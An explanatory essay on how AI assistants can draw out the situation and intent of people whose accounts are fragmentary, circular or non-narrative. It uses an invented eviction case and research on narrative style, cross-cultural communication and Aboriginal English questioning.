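# How an AI assistant should question people whose accounts are fragmentary, circular or not stories at all

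## What must an assistant find out, and what does an account of a problem look like?

An AI assistant is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types or says. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which all run on large language models, systems trained on huge quantities of text to produce more of it. People use these assistants to write code and essays, and also to get help with problems such as a pain that will not go away or a letter from a court. To answer such a person, an assistant, like a lawyer or a nurse, usually needs more information than the first message contains.

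An *account* is whatever a person says or writes to convey a problem, in any form. The person's *situation* consists of the facts, constraints and people involved in the problem. Their *intent* is what they want from the exchange, which they may not have stated or even decided. *Elicitation* means drawing out the person's situation and intent by asking questions, inviting them to go on, restating what they said so that they can correct it, or leaving them room to speak.

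### Why the request is not enough

Someone who asks a lawyer about a particular visa may really want to live and work near a partner, and a different visa may serve that better. *Intention and Context Elicitation with Large Language Models* (Goodson and Lu, 2023) uses this example to separate a client's intention from the context, meaning facts such as nationality that change which rules apply. The client may not know that either matters. The paper is about legal aid intake, the first conversation in which an organisation learns what a client's case is. Goodson and Lu complained that models at the time gave an overconfident "best guess" before learning what the client wanted, so they instructed a model to find out the intention and context before answering. They showed sample conversations but ran no experiment, so the paper matters now mainly as an early statement of the problem.

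More recent models still have this problem. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, built test conversations from court cases and asked four lawyers to read ten transcripts each. Some of the invented users wanted to stop a sheriff's sale of their home. Several chatbots, including recent ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, responded with ways to halt the sale, such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure lawyer thought they had skipped the main questions, which were whether these people could afford the house at all, whether they were eligible for an alternative to foreclosure, and whether a delay would at least give them time to sell at a better price. The chatbots answered a clear request without learning enough to know whether stopping the sale would help the owner.

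A personal injury lawyer in the same audit noticed that chatbots did not ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological injuries. In that lawyer's experience, clients talk about broken bones, or whatever seems most serious to them, and a competent adviser asks about the rest.

The audit involved only four lawyers, and the users' later messages were scripted, so even a chatbot's good questions went unanswered. The audit is therefore better evidence that models seldom ask for missing information than of how they would use a reply. It also showed that asking can carry a risk. One chatbot offered to fill in an immigration form and requested the user's arrest and removal history. The immigration lawyer objected because a chatbot conversation lacks the confidentiality that protects what a client tells a lawyer.

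Elicitation also involves more than clearing up ambiguous sentences. If a tenant writes, "My landlord promised to fix the heating in March," one short question settles whether the landlord made the promise in March or the repair is due then. But suppose the tenant writes, "Can I hold back rent if the heating is broken?" The question is clear, and an assistant could answer it correctly for the tenant's city and still fail the tenant badly if a court has already set a date to hear the landlord's case. Rereading the question won't reveal the court date, so the assistant has to ask or give the tenant a reason to mention it.

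The form of the question matters too. Bolton and Brace (2022), in their textbook on questionnaires, call a question closed if it has a limited set of possible answers, and open if the range of answers is unlimited or unknown. In conversation, the main difference is who decides what comes next. "Have you had any papers from a court?" is a closed question, and so is "What date is on the paper?", since it asks for one specific item. "What has been happening with the flat?" is open, because the speaker chooses what to tell and how. An invitation such as "Tell me about the flat" is also open, though it isn't phrased as a question.

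### One tenant, four messages

An open question can get almost any kind of answer, including a story. The linguists William Labov and Joshua Waletzky gave the classic definition of narrative in 1967. Goodwin (1997), in *Toward Families of Stories in Context*, quotes them as calling it "one method of recapitulating past experience", which puts the clauses in the same order as the events. Johnstone (2016) explains that a narrative must also show why the speaker is telling the story and why anyone should listen. A *narrative* is therefore an account that reports past events in the order in which they happened and says why they matter, and many accounts do neither.

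An invented case shows the difference. In January a tenant's employer cut their hours, and they couldn't pay the full rent. Then the heating failed, and the landlord has not repaired it. The tenant's son, who has asthma, slept at the tenant's sister's flat on the coldest nights. The sister had once withheld rent until her own landlord made a repair, and she recommended doing the same. So the tenant underpaid February's rent too, partly for lack of money and partly on purpose. On Tuesday 10 March the tenant received a paper setting a court hearing for Friday 20 March. Today is Wednesday, nine days before the hearing. The tenant wants to stay in the home.

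Here is how the tenant might put this to an assistant in order of time:

> In January my job cut my hours and I couldn't pay all the rent. Then the heating stopped working. My son has asthma and the cold was making him ill, so on the worst nights he slept at my sister's. She told me to keep some of the rent back until the landlord fixed it, like she did with hers. He still hasn't fixed it. So I was short in February as well, partly because of my hours and partly because I kept some back. On Tuesday I got a paper that says there's a court hearing on 20 March. I want us to stay here.

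The order of clauses in a message like this carries information. According to Johnstone, swapping two narrative clauses changes the order in which a listener must take the events to have happened. If "I kept some of the rent back" came before "the heating stopped working", the landlord would seem to have let the flat go cold after a dispute about money, which would be a different case. The hearing is hard to miss because it has its own sentence near the end, where the latest event normally comes in a story of this kind.

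The same tenant might equally begin with the child:

> My son has asthma and this winter has been really bad for him. It's the heating, it stopped and nobody comes, and he can't breathe right in the cold. He was at my sister's on the worst nights. She had a landlord like this, and she kept some of the rent back till he did the repair, and she said do that, so I did. I'd have been short anyway, January and February, they cut my hours. But I don't want to leave here, he just needs it to be warm. And now there's this paper that came Tuesday, about court on the 20th.

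Listeners tend to call this a *circular account*, meaning one that moves through linked topics and returns to its main point, or reaches it late. The order may seem straightforward to the tenant, for whom everything here is about the child's breathing and each topic leads to the next. A reader who decides from the first two lines what kind of message it is will write a helpful reply about asthma and damp, or about getting a landlord to make repairs, but will miss the court date. The tenant mentions it in the last clause, introduced with "and now there's this", as if it were just another problem. The message also doesn't make clear whether the heating failed before or after the first short payment, which an adviser might well need to know.

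In scraps, the facts look like this:

> rent short jan feb. hours cut. heating off, kept some back, sister said to. son has asthma. paper came tues, 20 march. dont want to move

This is a *fragmentary account*, given in short disconnected pieces with gaps in time, cause or people. It contains nearly everything in the first message, in about a quarter of the words, but it leaves out the word "court". Without that word, "20 march" could be the day the rent is due or the day someone is coming about the boiler, and a reader who does not ask about the "paper" will never find out. One closed question would be enough: what is the paper, and who sent it?

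Or the tenant might write almost nothing and paste in the paper itself:

> NOTICE OF PETITION (NON-PAYMENT). To the respondent tenant: The petitioner landlord has begun a proceeding to recover possession of the premises described in the petition, and seeks judgment for rent due for January and February, with costs and such other relief as the court finds proper. The court will hear the petition on 20 March at 9:30 a.m. in Part C. If you fail to appear, the court may enter judgment against you.
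>
> what do I do

A pasted document is one kind of *non-narrative account*, as are lists, general statements and bare requests. Here the document gives the hearing, its date and its consequence. A language model should find these easily, though it needs today's date to work out that nine days remain. The message leaves out the heating, the asthma and the lost hours, and it doesn't separate the rent that the tenant held back for a reason from the rest of the unpaid rent. Nor does "what do I do" show whether the tenant hopes to stay, to get a few more weeks, or to leave without a debt. An assistant that only explains the notice, however clearly, has dealt with the landlord's account of the problem without finding out the tenant's.

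None of the four messages includes the flat's location, and tenancy law varies from place to place, so the assistant needs to ask where the flat is, even in reply to the neat story.

### Why the hearing comes first

Because of the paper, advice to this tenant should start with going to court, rather than with repairs or help towards the rent. A tenant who doesn't turn up can lose the home, however good the reasons for the missing rent. New York Courts' *What happens if the tenant does not appear in Court* explains that, in that state, if the landlord's side tells the court that the tenant properly received the papers and the tenant is absent, the judge may decide the case anyway, which is called a default judgment. The court may then issue a warrant of eviction, a sheriff's deputy posts a 14-day notice at the home, and after that the sheriff may remove the tenant. The court advises anyone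 who receives such papers to appear as directed and to contact a legal services provider as soon as possible.

Defaults are common. Washington State's Office of Civil Legal Aid (OCLA, 2025) found that 37.5% of eviction cases in six of the state's counties ended in default, ranging from 20.9% in Clark County to 48% in Snohomish County. For the Massachusetts Law Reform Institute's *The Default Project* (2022), volunteers attended every session of the state's Housing Court in March 2019 and recorded 621 tenants who lost by default. More than 80% of them probably lost their homes. That figure doesn't show how many would have kept their homes by attending, since some had weak cases, but it gives an idea of what is at stake in nine days.

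The volunteers also knocked on doors and interviewed 123 of these tenants. Most had never got to court. Many said that the summons had not reached them. Others had paid what they owed and assumed the matter was closed, or had heard from the landlord or a property manager that they didn't need to come. Some had the papers but were unclear about the date, time or place. A few reached the building but lost because they were late or could not find the courtroom. So an assistant that has spotted "20 March" still needs to find out whether the tenant plans to go, whether anyone has told them not to, and who will look after the boy that morning.

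The other facts still matter, but now partly as things to raise at the hearing or with a lawyer beforehand. The failed heating may help explain why the tenant held back rent, and the cut hours may affect what repayment the tenant could honestly promise.

### How people write to chatbots

The four messages are invented, and nobody has counted how often real people write in each form. We have better evidence that people mix personal disclosure with requests. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid for their complete histories. In each country, between 55% and 64% of conversations were personal, meaning neither work nor coursework. This broad category includes health worries, but also translation and creative writing. The users came from a site for paid online piecework,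 so they do not represent their countries.

One of the two researchers then read 400 conversations that a classifier had marked as mainly expressive, a label for sharing feelings, statements or reflections. Pure venting was rare, because nearly everyone also wanted something, and the request could not be separated from what they disclosed. A user in Brazil pasted a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation, then described a religious role they were preparing for and an illness that made it hard to fulfil. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella observe that by then the question was no longer about the verse. By the end of the period, the classifier was marking roughly a fifth of all conversations as mainly expressive. That figure is an upper bound, because a human reader agreed with the label only 35% of the time.

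Legal requests show something similar. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) used a language model to label 2,122 English-language chatbot conversations, 972 of which sought legal guidance. A quarter of those 972 touched more than one area of law, as the tenant's might, and in 31.4% the user asked for guidance only after the opening message. The sample was deliberately rich in legal matters, so these are not rates for chatbot use in general. The median conversation had only two messages from the user, so an assistant that puts off an important question may not get to ask it.

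Most users also state a loose, high-level goal, as Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, an analysis of 249,834 conversations with Claude. When the stakes are high, users talk for longer, about 12 turns compared with 6 or 7 for trivial tasks, and their wording is somewhat more precise.

People are also curter with a machine than with a person. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had a language model score customer-service messages on a five-point scale. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to a chatbot, and their vocabulary was slightly more varied. Informativeness and clarity did not differ significantly. Participants in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), who worked with both a human partner and a chatbot, described the same shift in their own behaviour. One called the chatbot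 sessions "very transactional". Another reported being stricter with the chatbot but also more detailed. Frightened people facing eviction may not behave like customers seeking a refund, but a blunt message can still be informative, as the tenant's fragments are.

Zhang and Yu also tried tidying up such messages. They trained a model on chats between people to recognise what a customer wanted, then had a second model rewrite chatbot users' messages in the more polished style before the first model read them. Accuracy fell by 1.9%, and they suspect the rewriting blurred cues to what the customer meant. Training on a mixture of original, curt and elaborate messages instead raised accuracy by 2.9%. The effects are small and the task was only to pick a category from a list, but they are some evidence against turning the tenant's fragments into a neat story before working out what the tenant needs.

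## How do people's ways of telling a problem differ, and how far does culture explain it?

The first of the tenant's four messages seems the most orderly because it resembles the stories that Labov and Waletzky analysed in 1967. They worked from recorded interviews, where asking people whether they had ever nearly died reliably drew out a story. The answers had up to five parts. The orientation introduces the people, place and time, the complication tells what happened, the evaluation shows why it mattered, and the resolution tells how it ended. Some speakers add a coda, a remark such as "and that was that", which brings the listener back to the present. In 1972 Labov added a sixth part, the abstract, which comes first and summarises the story in a sentence or so.

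Labov and Waletzky were describing what speakers did, and many of their stories had no coda, but a list of parts easily becomes a checklist. *An exploration of automated narrative analysis via machine learning* describes a related scheme, story grammar, in which an episode needs an initiating event, an action and a consequence, linked by time and cause. Clinicians score children's stories for these elements to help diagnose language impairments. The paper treats the elements as largely the same across many cultures, and scoring stories as less open to cultural bias than other tests. *Development and preliminary psychometric evaluation of a Narrative Comprehension Assessment*, which concerns Indian children, uses a similar list but adds that the materials and procedures have to suit the child's language and culture.

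Competent speakers are probably more likely to leave out the evaluation than any other part of a story. In *The development of narrative skills in Turkish-speaking children*, the adult narrators kept mainly to the plot even though the researchers had told them to report the character's thoughts and emotions, perhaps because they expected any listener who knew the culture to see what the events meant. A listener from elsewhere might conclude that the story had no point.

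### Two children at sharing time

The best-known study of stories that do not fit a listener's expectations is *Sharing time* (Michaels, 1981), set in an ethnically mixed first-grade classroom in the United States. Michaels observed a daily activity in which children told the class about an object or something that had happened to them, and the teacher asked questions to help each child organise the story. Michaels saw this as practice for writing, where a child has to spell out what a listener at home would already know.

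Some children's stories were topic-centred, keeping to a single topic that a listener could easily identify. Others were topic-associating, moving through a series of anecdotes that often changed the time, place and main characters. The children telling these stories joined the anecdotes with little more than "and" and didn't say what they had in common. They often marked a change of episode by pitch and tempo instead of words.

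Mindy, a white child, brought two candles she had made at day camp and began by describing their colours. The teacher asked her to explain from the start how she made them, as if nobody knew anything about candles. She then asked what Mindy did first and what gave a candle its shape. Mindy described the hot wax, the string and the repeated dipping, first in wax and then in water. Together, Mindy and the teacher produced a set of instructions that Mindy probably wouldn't have given unprompted.

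Deena, who was Black, talked about a new coat. She had seen it on the couch and was reading something on the bag, and her big sister told her to keep the bag away from the baby. The teacher told her to stick with the coat. Deena went on to talk about a young cousin who was crying because he couldn't go outside, and the teacher asked what that had to do with the coat.

At least part of this is easy to follow on a second reading, because plastic bags carry warnings about suffocation, so the coat, the bag and the baby belong together. The cousin's place is harder to see, and the extract alone can't prove that Deena had a theme in mind for the whole story. But the teacher had already decided that the topic was the coat, and asked Deena to justify everything else by its connection to the coat. The same teacher had asked Mindy for the next part of what she was already telling.

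*Teachers' Differential Treatment of Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Students during Sharing Time* (Méndez Barletta, 2008) reviewed 19 studies of such classrooms. When teachers interrupted topic-associating children in this way, the children tended to stop talking or give one- or two-word answers. Deena's teacher thought that children who talked like this had not planned what to say. Deena later complained that the teacher kept stopping her when she had hardly started.

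Six-year-olds do sometimes ramble, but a listener who assumes that a child is rambling can miss how the story is organised. The linguist James Paul Gee showed this in 1985 with a story by a seven-year-old Black girl whose teacher had found it incoherent. He found that she organised it through repetition, parallel phrases and changes in her voice. If a child typed the same words to an assistant, it would miss the changes in voice, and so some of the signs that a new episode had begun.

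### How strong is the link with race or culture?

Michaels thought the trouble came from a mismatch between two sets of conventions rather than from racism. In a second-grade class she described in 1984, according to Méndez Barletta's review, 96% of the white children used a topic-centred style, compared with 34% of the Black boys and 27% of the Black girls. The gap is large, but about a third of the Black children also used the style associated with white children.

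Hyon and Sulzby (1994), in *African American kindergartners' spoken narratives*, then looked at 48 stories from Black children in low-income urban families. Méndez Barletta gives the counts as 28 topic-centred, 16 topic-associating and four unclear. Guessing from the child's race that a story would be topic-associating would have been wrong for 28 of the 44 stories that fitted either label. The same guess would have been right much more often in Michaels's second grade. The results needn't contradict each other, because the two groups differed in age and Hyon and Sulzby used interviews rather than turns in front of a class. But the results make it hard to treat topic-associating talk as the normal style of Black children.

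The task also seems to matter. Gorman, Fiestas and colleagues gave wordless picture books to 60 Black, Latino and white first and second graders and found no significant difference between the groups in how they organised their stories. Because a picture book already has an order that a child can follow by turning the pages, the study is a poor test of how children arrange their own experiences, but it does show that the same children can produce a different kind of account when the task changes.

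Social class is another possible explanation. Michaels's Berkeley classroom was half middle-class white and half working-class Black, so comparing the two halves can't show whether race or class explains the difference. The research is also narrower than its influence might suggest. Michaels wrote or co-wrote eight of the 19 studies in Méndez Barletta's review, and four of them use Deena as the example of topic-associating talk.

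Culture still has an effect. Snow and Dickinson, in *Social sources of narrative skills at home and at school*, cite research showing that the form of stories varies more with culture and class than grammar does. This is partly because of what children hear at home. According to the *Global TALES feasibility study*, some parents build on whatever the child has just mentioned, while others repeat their questions or keep changing the topic, and children tend to adopt the style their parents use.

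But families in similar circumstances can differ a great deal. Snow and Dickinson recorded mealtimes in ten low-income, English-speaking American families with children in or about to enter preschool. The meals lasted from three minutes to almost 50. In two families nobody told a story, while in another, stories made up a third of the talk. Ten families are too few to support estimates about a population, but they show why a label such as "low-income" or "Black" is a poor guide to how a particular child learned to tell things.

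Classrooms can also have their own *discourse norms*, which are a community's shared expectations of how a certain kind of talk should be organised. Méndez Barletta notes that American teachers often told children to keep to one thing, choose something important, and leave out private family matters and television. In a Madrid kindergarten that David Poveda observed, children talked freely about family problems, films and video games in the equivalent activity. Deena's teacher was applying an idea of a good contribution that not all schools share.

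### When the reasons come first

The linguist John Gumperz studied conversations in which people shared a language but had different ways of showing what mattered. In Britain in the 1970s, he and his colleagues noticed that South Asian speakers of English often gave the background first and worked towards their main point. British listeners, who expected the point near the beginning, could mistake the background for the answer or lose patience before the answer came.

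Linda Young gave the clearest example in a 1982 collection that Gumperz edited. She recorded Chinese speakers of English in business discussions. One speaker, who wanted to cut a television advertising budget, began with the rising cost of raw materials from Japan, then the exchange rate, then the company's advertising spending the year before. The speaker made the proposal only after that, introducing it with "so". English-speaking listeners told Young that they had trouble finding the point. Chinese listeners felt that opening with the proposal would have sounded pushy, and that giving the reasons first prepared people to accept it.

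The order is logical once a listener knows to wait for the "so". It is also familiar in English. Someone asking a manager for a week off at a busy time will often start with a sick parent and the cost of flights. Young's examples came from people asking for money or proposing a change of plan, and speakers of any background probably tend to lead up to such requests gently. So the difference may lie partly in how often people use this order and how listeners interpret it.

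Roberts, Sarangi and Moss (2004), in *Presentation of self and symptoms in primary care consultations*, looked at how patients began their visits to London doctors. Patients who had grown up with local ways of speaking English tended to give the symptom, say something about when or how it came on, and convey their attitude to it, for instance that they wouldn't normally bother the doctor about a cough. Some patients from other language backgrounds arranged these elements differently or left one unstated. The doctor then had to work out what was worrying the patient as well as what was wrong.

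Even when doctor and patient both speak fluent English, a difference in which words they stress can change the meaning of an account. Swinglehurst, Roberts and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond the 'dyad'*, describe a patient bitten by a dog while he was on holiday in Nigeria. He told the doctor that the owner, whom he knew, said the dog went to the vet regularly, "but that's what they said", stressing "they" and "what". In his variety of English, this signalled doubt about the owner's word. A speaker of standard British English would have stressed "told" and "said" instead. The doctor took the remark as reassurance, judged the risk of rabies low, and told the patient he didn't need a vaccination.

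In writing, the doubt is somewhat easier to see, because the "but" stands out and no stress pattern competes with it. Typing to an assistant can therefore remove a source of misunderstanding, but it can also remove useful signals like those in Deena's voice. The patient also hesitated, laughed and said "but" again, and the doctor did not follow up on these hints. Swinglehurst and her colleagues chose the case because it was revealing, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

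Doctors may notice only that a consultation feels disorderly. In *Circling the undefined*, a study of intercultural consultations in Swedish primary care, a trainee doctor described a patient's symptoms as coming at them "like a cloud". Another complained that whole families turned up to a ten-minute appointment for one child's tonsillitis, each with something to discuss. According to the study, part of the difficulty was that doctors wrongly assumed patients agreed with them about what a consultation is for and how it should go. A patient who has waited weeks for an appointment, and doesn't know that it covers only one complaint, has good reason to mention every complaint. It would be a mistake to infer a way of thinking from this gap in knowledge about Swedish clinics, which a sentence of explanation could fill.

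### Diagrams of whole cultures

In 1966 the American linguist Robert Kaplan more or less inferred how people think from how they write. He had read about six hundred English compositions by foreign students, and thought that their paragraphs went wrong in ways that depended on the students' first languages. He drew five small diagrams to show the differences. English was a straight arrow pointing down, "Oriental" writing was a spiral that circled its subject without approaching it directly, and "Semitic" writing was a zigzag of parallel statements. The "Romance" and "Russian" lines veered away and came back.

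Kaplan wanted to help teachers, and he reasonably pointed out that a student with good grammar could still write an essay that an American professor found badly organised. But his diagrams imply much more than that. The essays were in the students' second language, so their organisation could reflect limited English, or what earlier teachers had and hadn't taught, as easily as Chinese or Arabic habits of thought. Bernard Mohan and Winnie Lo argued in 1985 that Chinese prose has no general preference for indirectness, and that schools in Hong Kong had drilled students in sentences but given them little practice in organising an essay. The straight arrow for English also shows what composition textbooks recommend, which plenty of English prose doesn't follow.

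By 1987 Kaplan accepted that he had overstated the case and that writers in any language can use all of the patterns. The research that remains is more modest and compares particular kinds of text, such as request letters or grant proposals, written by people in particular settings. The spiral still appears, mostly in training materials for people who work with foreigners, and it may be one reason "circular" sounds like a description of a culture.

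Such materials also tend to borrow the distinction between high-context and low-context communication, which the anthropologist Edward Hall set out in *Beyond Culture* in 1976. In high-context communication, most of the information lies in the setting or in what people already know, whereas in low-context communication nearly all of it has to be put into words. Hall placed Japan towards the high-context end of a scale, and the Germans and German-speaking Swiss towards the low-context end.

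Hall's own example of twins and lawyers is more useful than the scale. He observed that twins who grew up together can communicate in far fewer words than two lawyers in a courtroom. All four might come from the same town, but the pairs differ in how much they share and how much depends on having the words on record. Both can change for one person within an hour. The tenant can say "the heating again" to the sister, but a stranger, or an assistant with no information about the flat, needs a good deal more, whatever the tenant's nationality.

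The ranking of countries has much weaker support. In 2008, Peter Cardon reviewed its use in research on business communication and found that Hall had never explained how he arrived at it, and that studies testing it often failed to find the expected differences. So "high-context" can usefully describe a message that relies on unstated knowledge, but it is a bad reason to expect such a message from someone with a Japanese name.

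### Reasons for not telling a story

The people discussed so far all had a story to tell, but differed in how they arranged it. The philosopher Galen Strawson argued in *Against Narrativity* (2004) that some people don't experience their lives as stories. He rejected two popular claims, the psychological claim that human beings naturally see their lives as some kind of narrative and the ethical claim that they should, because a good life requires it.

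Strawson divided people roughly into Diachronics, who feel that the self they are now was there in the past and will be there in the future, and Episodics, who have little or no such feeling. He counted himself an Episodic. He knew he had a past and remembered parts of it, but he didn't feel that its events had happened to the self he was now, and he had no interest in making a story out of them. He thought people who insist on narrative were generalising from their own case.

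Marya Schechtman, whose account of personal identity Strawson had criticised, replied in 2007 that he defined narrative too strictly. In her view, people must recognise that they have to answer for what they did and provide for their future, which requires a basic, mostly unspoken grasp of how past, present and future connect. They needn't feel close to their past selves or think of life as having a plot, so Strawson, who pays his debts and keeps appointments, would qualify.

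Schechtman's reply seems right about practical matters, which are what people usually bring to an assistant. An Episodic tenant, for example, could still say when the heating failed. Strawson's evidence was mostly introspection and the testimony of writers he admired, so it doesn't show how common Episodics are. Still, his argument is a useful warning about questions that presuppose a story. "How did you get to this point in your life?" may get very little from someone who could give a full list of dates, bills and names.

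Other people would tell a story if they could, or if they felt safe doing so. In 1995 the sociologist Arthur Frank, writing about serious illness, described "chaos narratives", in which the speaker goes from one trouble to another with "and then and then and then" and nothing seems to cause anything else. Frank thought that people need some distance from events to put them in order, and someone in the middle of an illness may not have it.

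It is unclear whether trauma fragments memory, though many clinicians believe it does. That belief has serious consequences in asylum interviews, where officials may mistake gaps for lies. In 2016 David Rubin and colleagues compared 30 adults who had post-traumatic stress disorder with 30 who had lived through similar events without developing it. They found no overall difference between the groups across 28 measures of coherence, and by some measures people's accounts of trauma were more coherent than their accounts of other memories. Trauma may make an account fragmentary, but fragmentation is poor evidence of trauma, and a coherent account does not rule it out.

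Speaking a second language can shorten an account without affecting memory. In *Experiences of French Speaking Immigrants and Non-immigrants Accessing Health Care Services*, a Canadian study, one immigrant searching for words with an English-speaking doctor came up with "my eyes make water". Another patient looked up vocabulary in a dictionary before the appointment. French-speaking patients who were not immigrants also had trouble explaining themselves in English, which helps to separate the effect of language from that of culture. One of them put off seeing a doctor because they couldn't describe what they felt well enough to say whether it was a cold or flu.

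Autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and other forms of neurodivergence can affect both what a person includes and what a listener follows. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along chains of eight. All-autistic chains kept as much of the story as non-autistic chains, while mixed chains lost more. This suggested that the two groups had difficulty communicating with each other, rather than that autistic people had a communication deficit. The researchers repeated the experiment with 311 people and reported in 2025 that mixed chains did about as well as the others. The larger study weakens the case for a barrier between the groups, but neither experiment supports the view that autistic people are generally worse at passing on information.

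Some people know what they could say but choose not to say it. Pollock (2007), in *Maintaining face in the presentation of depression*, used accounts from patients and their doctors to show how people with depression try to protect their privacy and dignity in the consultation. A patient who tries to appear composed may give the doctor a brief, tidy account that omits the main problem. Shame about debt or violence at home could easily lead someone to do the same. A more ordinary cause is haste, and someone typing on a phone on a bus may leave out much of the story.

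These causes also combine, which makes them hard for an observer to tell apart. Swinglehurst and colleagues give the example of a man at a Swiss pain clinic who had fled a war ten years earlier and spoke very little French. An earlier consent form had mentioned paralysis, and he was afraid of the spinal injection the doctor was proposing. His fear seems to have been related to the war. He tried to explain, gave up, and said that he didn't know how to explain well. The doctor then changed the subject and obtained his consent. A transcript of the man's words would look fragmentary, but it would not show how much his limited French, the war and the doctor's change of subject each contributed.

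### Who decides that an account is circular?

Courtney Cazden and Michaels had one adult re-record children's sharing-time stories in standard English, to hide the children's accents while keeping each child's rhythm and intonation. They played the recordings to five white and five Black graduate students. The white listeners tended to find a topic-associating story by a Black girl hard to follow, and some guessed that she was doing badly at school. The Black listeners were more likely to find it well formed and interesting, and to think that she was bright. Ten graduate students are too few to represent Black and white listeners in general. But they all heard the same recording, so the differences in how coherent it seemed must have come from the listeners.

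Listeners' expectations about a speaker can also affect how they judge that speaker. Gardner-Neblett, De Marco and Ebright (2022) gave Black and white teachers a stronger and a weaker story, supposedly told by either a Black or a white child. The University of Michigan's summary, *Racial biases seen when white teachers hear low-quality stories*, reports that Black and white teachers judged the children similarly when the story was strong. With the weaker story, white teachers saw the Black child more negatively than the white child, although the words were identical. Listeners with low expectations of a speaker's group may therefore give that speaker less benefit of the doubt when the account is hard to follow.

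Some accounts are still less clear than others because they leave out facts that any listener would need. The tenant's scraps never mention a court, and they would puzzle the sister too if she had not heard about the paper. When the main point comes late, the listener still gets everything they need, and whether it seems late depends on where they expected to find it. Listeners can fairly call an account "circular" if they remember that the word describes their own difficulty in following it.

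An assistant also can't tell much about who wrote a message from its form. People from many backgrounds use Deena's style, put reasons before a request, or write in disconnected scraps, and they do each for different reasons. In Hyon and Sulzby's sample, guessing a child's style from even a fairly specific description (Black, low-income, urban, about five years old) would have been wrong more often than right. An assistant usually knows far less than that about the person typing, but it can see from the message what the person has already said and which facts are still missing.

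## Does a direct question work the same way with everyone?

An assistant that can see which facts are missing can ask for them directly. But someone who asks a question also claims a right to know, puts the other person under some pressure to reply, and often hints at which reply would be welcome. People learn different rules for asking and answering questions as they learn to talk.

The most detailed evidence comes from Australia, where the linguist Diana Eades has spent decades studying how Aboriginal people use English and how courts understand them. Aboriginal English is a range of dialects, some very close to the English of other Australians and others closer to Kriol, a separate language that grew out of earlier contact between Aboriginal people and English speakers. Differences in how people ask and answer questions are harder to notice than unfamiliar grammar, and Eades argues in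 *Understanding Aboriginal silence in legal contexts* (2007) that speakers of quite similar dialects often fail to recognise these differences.

### Asking and answering in Aboriginal English

*Aboriginal English in the Courts*, a Queensland Government handbook from 2000 that draws on Eades's research, has many of the clearest examples. Among Aboriginal people, direct questions are normal for background facts such as where someone comes from. To learn something more personal, people tend to offer information of their own, hint at what they would like to know, and wait. A lawyer who asks "Why did you leave the party?" may therefore seem hostile and learn little. The lawyer could instead say, "I'm wondering about that party. Maybe there was some trouble," and stop talking. After a while the witness might explain that Ken was drunk and the kids were frightened.

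This method has an obvious weakness, because "maybe there was some trouble" suggests an answer. Courts restrict leading questions for that reason, and the handbook warns lawyers about the conflict.

Waiting for an answer matters as much as the hint. Eades (2016), in *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use*, explains that in many Western societies, a pause of more than about a second in an interview suggests that the speaker has nothing to say or is making something up. But in much Aboriginal conversation, silence is an ordinary part of an answer. Suppose a lawyer asks, "What happened after the fight?" and the witness thinks for three seconds. The lawyer gets uncomfortable and adds, "Did you go home?" The witness says yes, and the lawyer may never hear what the witness was about to say.

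Much of the early evidence about silence was anecdotal or came from courts and classrooms. In 2009 Ilana Mushin and Rod Gardner used conversation analysis, the turn-by-turn study of recorded talk, to examine everyday conversations in a remote Aboriginal community. They found long silences that the speakers didn't treat as a problem. This supports Eades, although old friends anywhere may be comfortable saying nothing. In the same year, Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed replies to yes/no questions in ten languages from around the world and found that the average gap was under half a second in each. None of the ten was Australian, but the result is a reason to be careful with claims that whole cultures converse slowly.

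The best-known of these findings is *gratuitous concurrence*, which means saying yes to a question whether or not one agrees with or understands it. In one interview in the handbook, the questioner explained that the other person didn't have to say anything, then asked, "Now, do you have to tell me that story?" The person said yes. They also said yes when asked whether the questioner was making them tell it, and again when asked whether they were telling it because they wanted to.

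A yes of this kind can show willingness to cooperate, or resignation. It is especially common when the questioner has authority and asks one yes/no question after another. Asking "Do you understand?" doesn't help, because the answer is likely to be yes too.

Either-or questions cause a related problem. A speaker of Aboriginal English might answer yes to "Were you at the camp or already at the pub?", often meaning the pub, because it came last. The Queensland Government advises lawyers to mention the two possibilities in separate sentences and then say, "Tell me where you were."

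Answering yes to a negative question can mean no. In some varieties of Aboriginal English, a person who answers "Didn't you see him?" with "Yes" means "Yes, that's right, I didn't." Japanese works much the same way. A listener can't reverse every such answer, though, because a speaker who knows both conventions may switch between them.

Requests for exact numbers can also fail, even when the witness knows the answer. A witness asked how many people were there may list their names, and one asked what time something happened may say "Just about on dark." These are good answers, and a list of names is arguably better than a number. If a lawyer insists on a figure, the witness may supply one that turns out to be wrong, which can look like a lie. The handbook suggests asking whether the event came after sunset, before the moon rose, or before a certain person arrived. But that produces a string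 of yes/no questions, which it elsewhere tells lawyers to avoid. Asking the witness what else was going on at the time seems safer.

### What lawyers and courts missed

In 1988 a Queensland jury convicted Robyn Kina of murdering her partner, who had abused her. Her lawyers had not found out her story, so the jury never heard her defence. In 1993 an appeal court unanimously found a miscarriage of justice. According to Eades, who has written about the linguistic evidence in the case, the judges noted that none of the lawyers had any training in communicating with Aboriginal clients. The leading judgment attributed the failure to a mixture of "cultural, psychological and personal factors", so dialect alone does not explain it.

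A hostile questioner can also exploit gratuitous concurrence. In 1994 police officers picked up three Aboriginal boys, aged 12, 13 and 14, in central Brisbane and left them at night in Pinkenba, an industrial area on the edge of the city. *Aborginal English in the Legal System* (Suarez, 1999) reports that after the officers were charged with depriving the boys of their liberty, a defence lawyer repeatedly called the boys liars when they were silent, and eventually they said yes to anything. The magistrate dismissed the charges on the grounds that the boys had gone willingly. Age and fear could have produced the same answers in children of any background, so the case is weak evidence of a cultural difference, but it does show how unreliable such answers can be.

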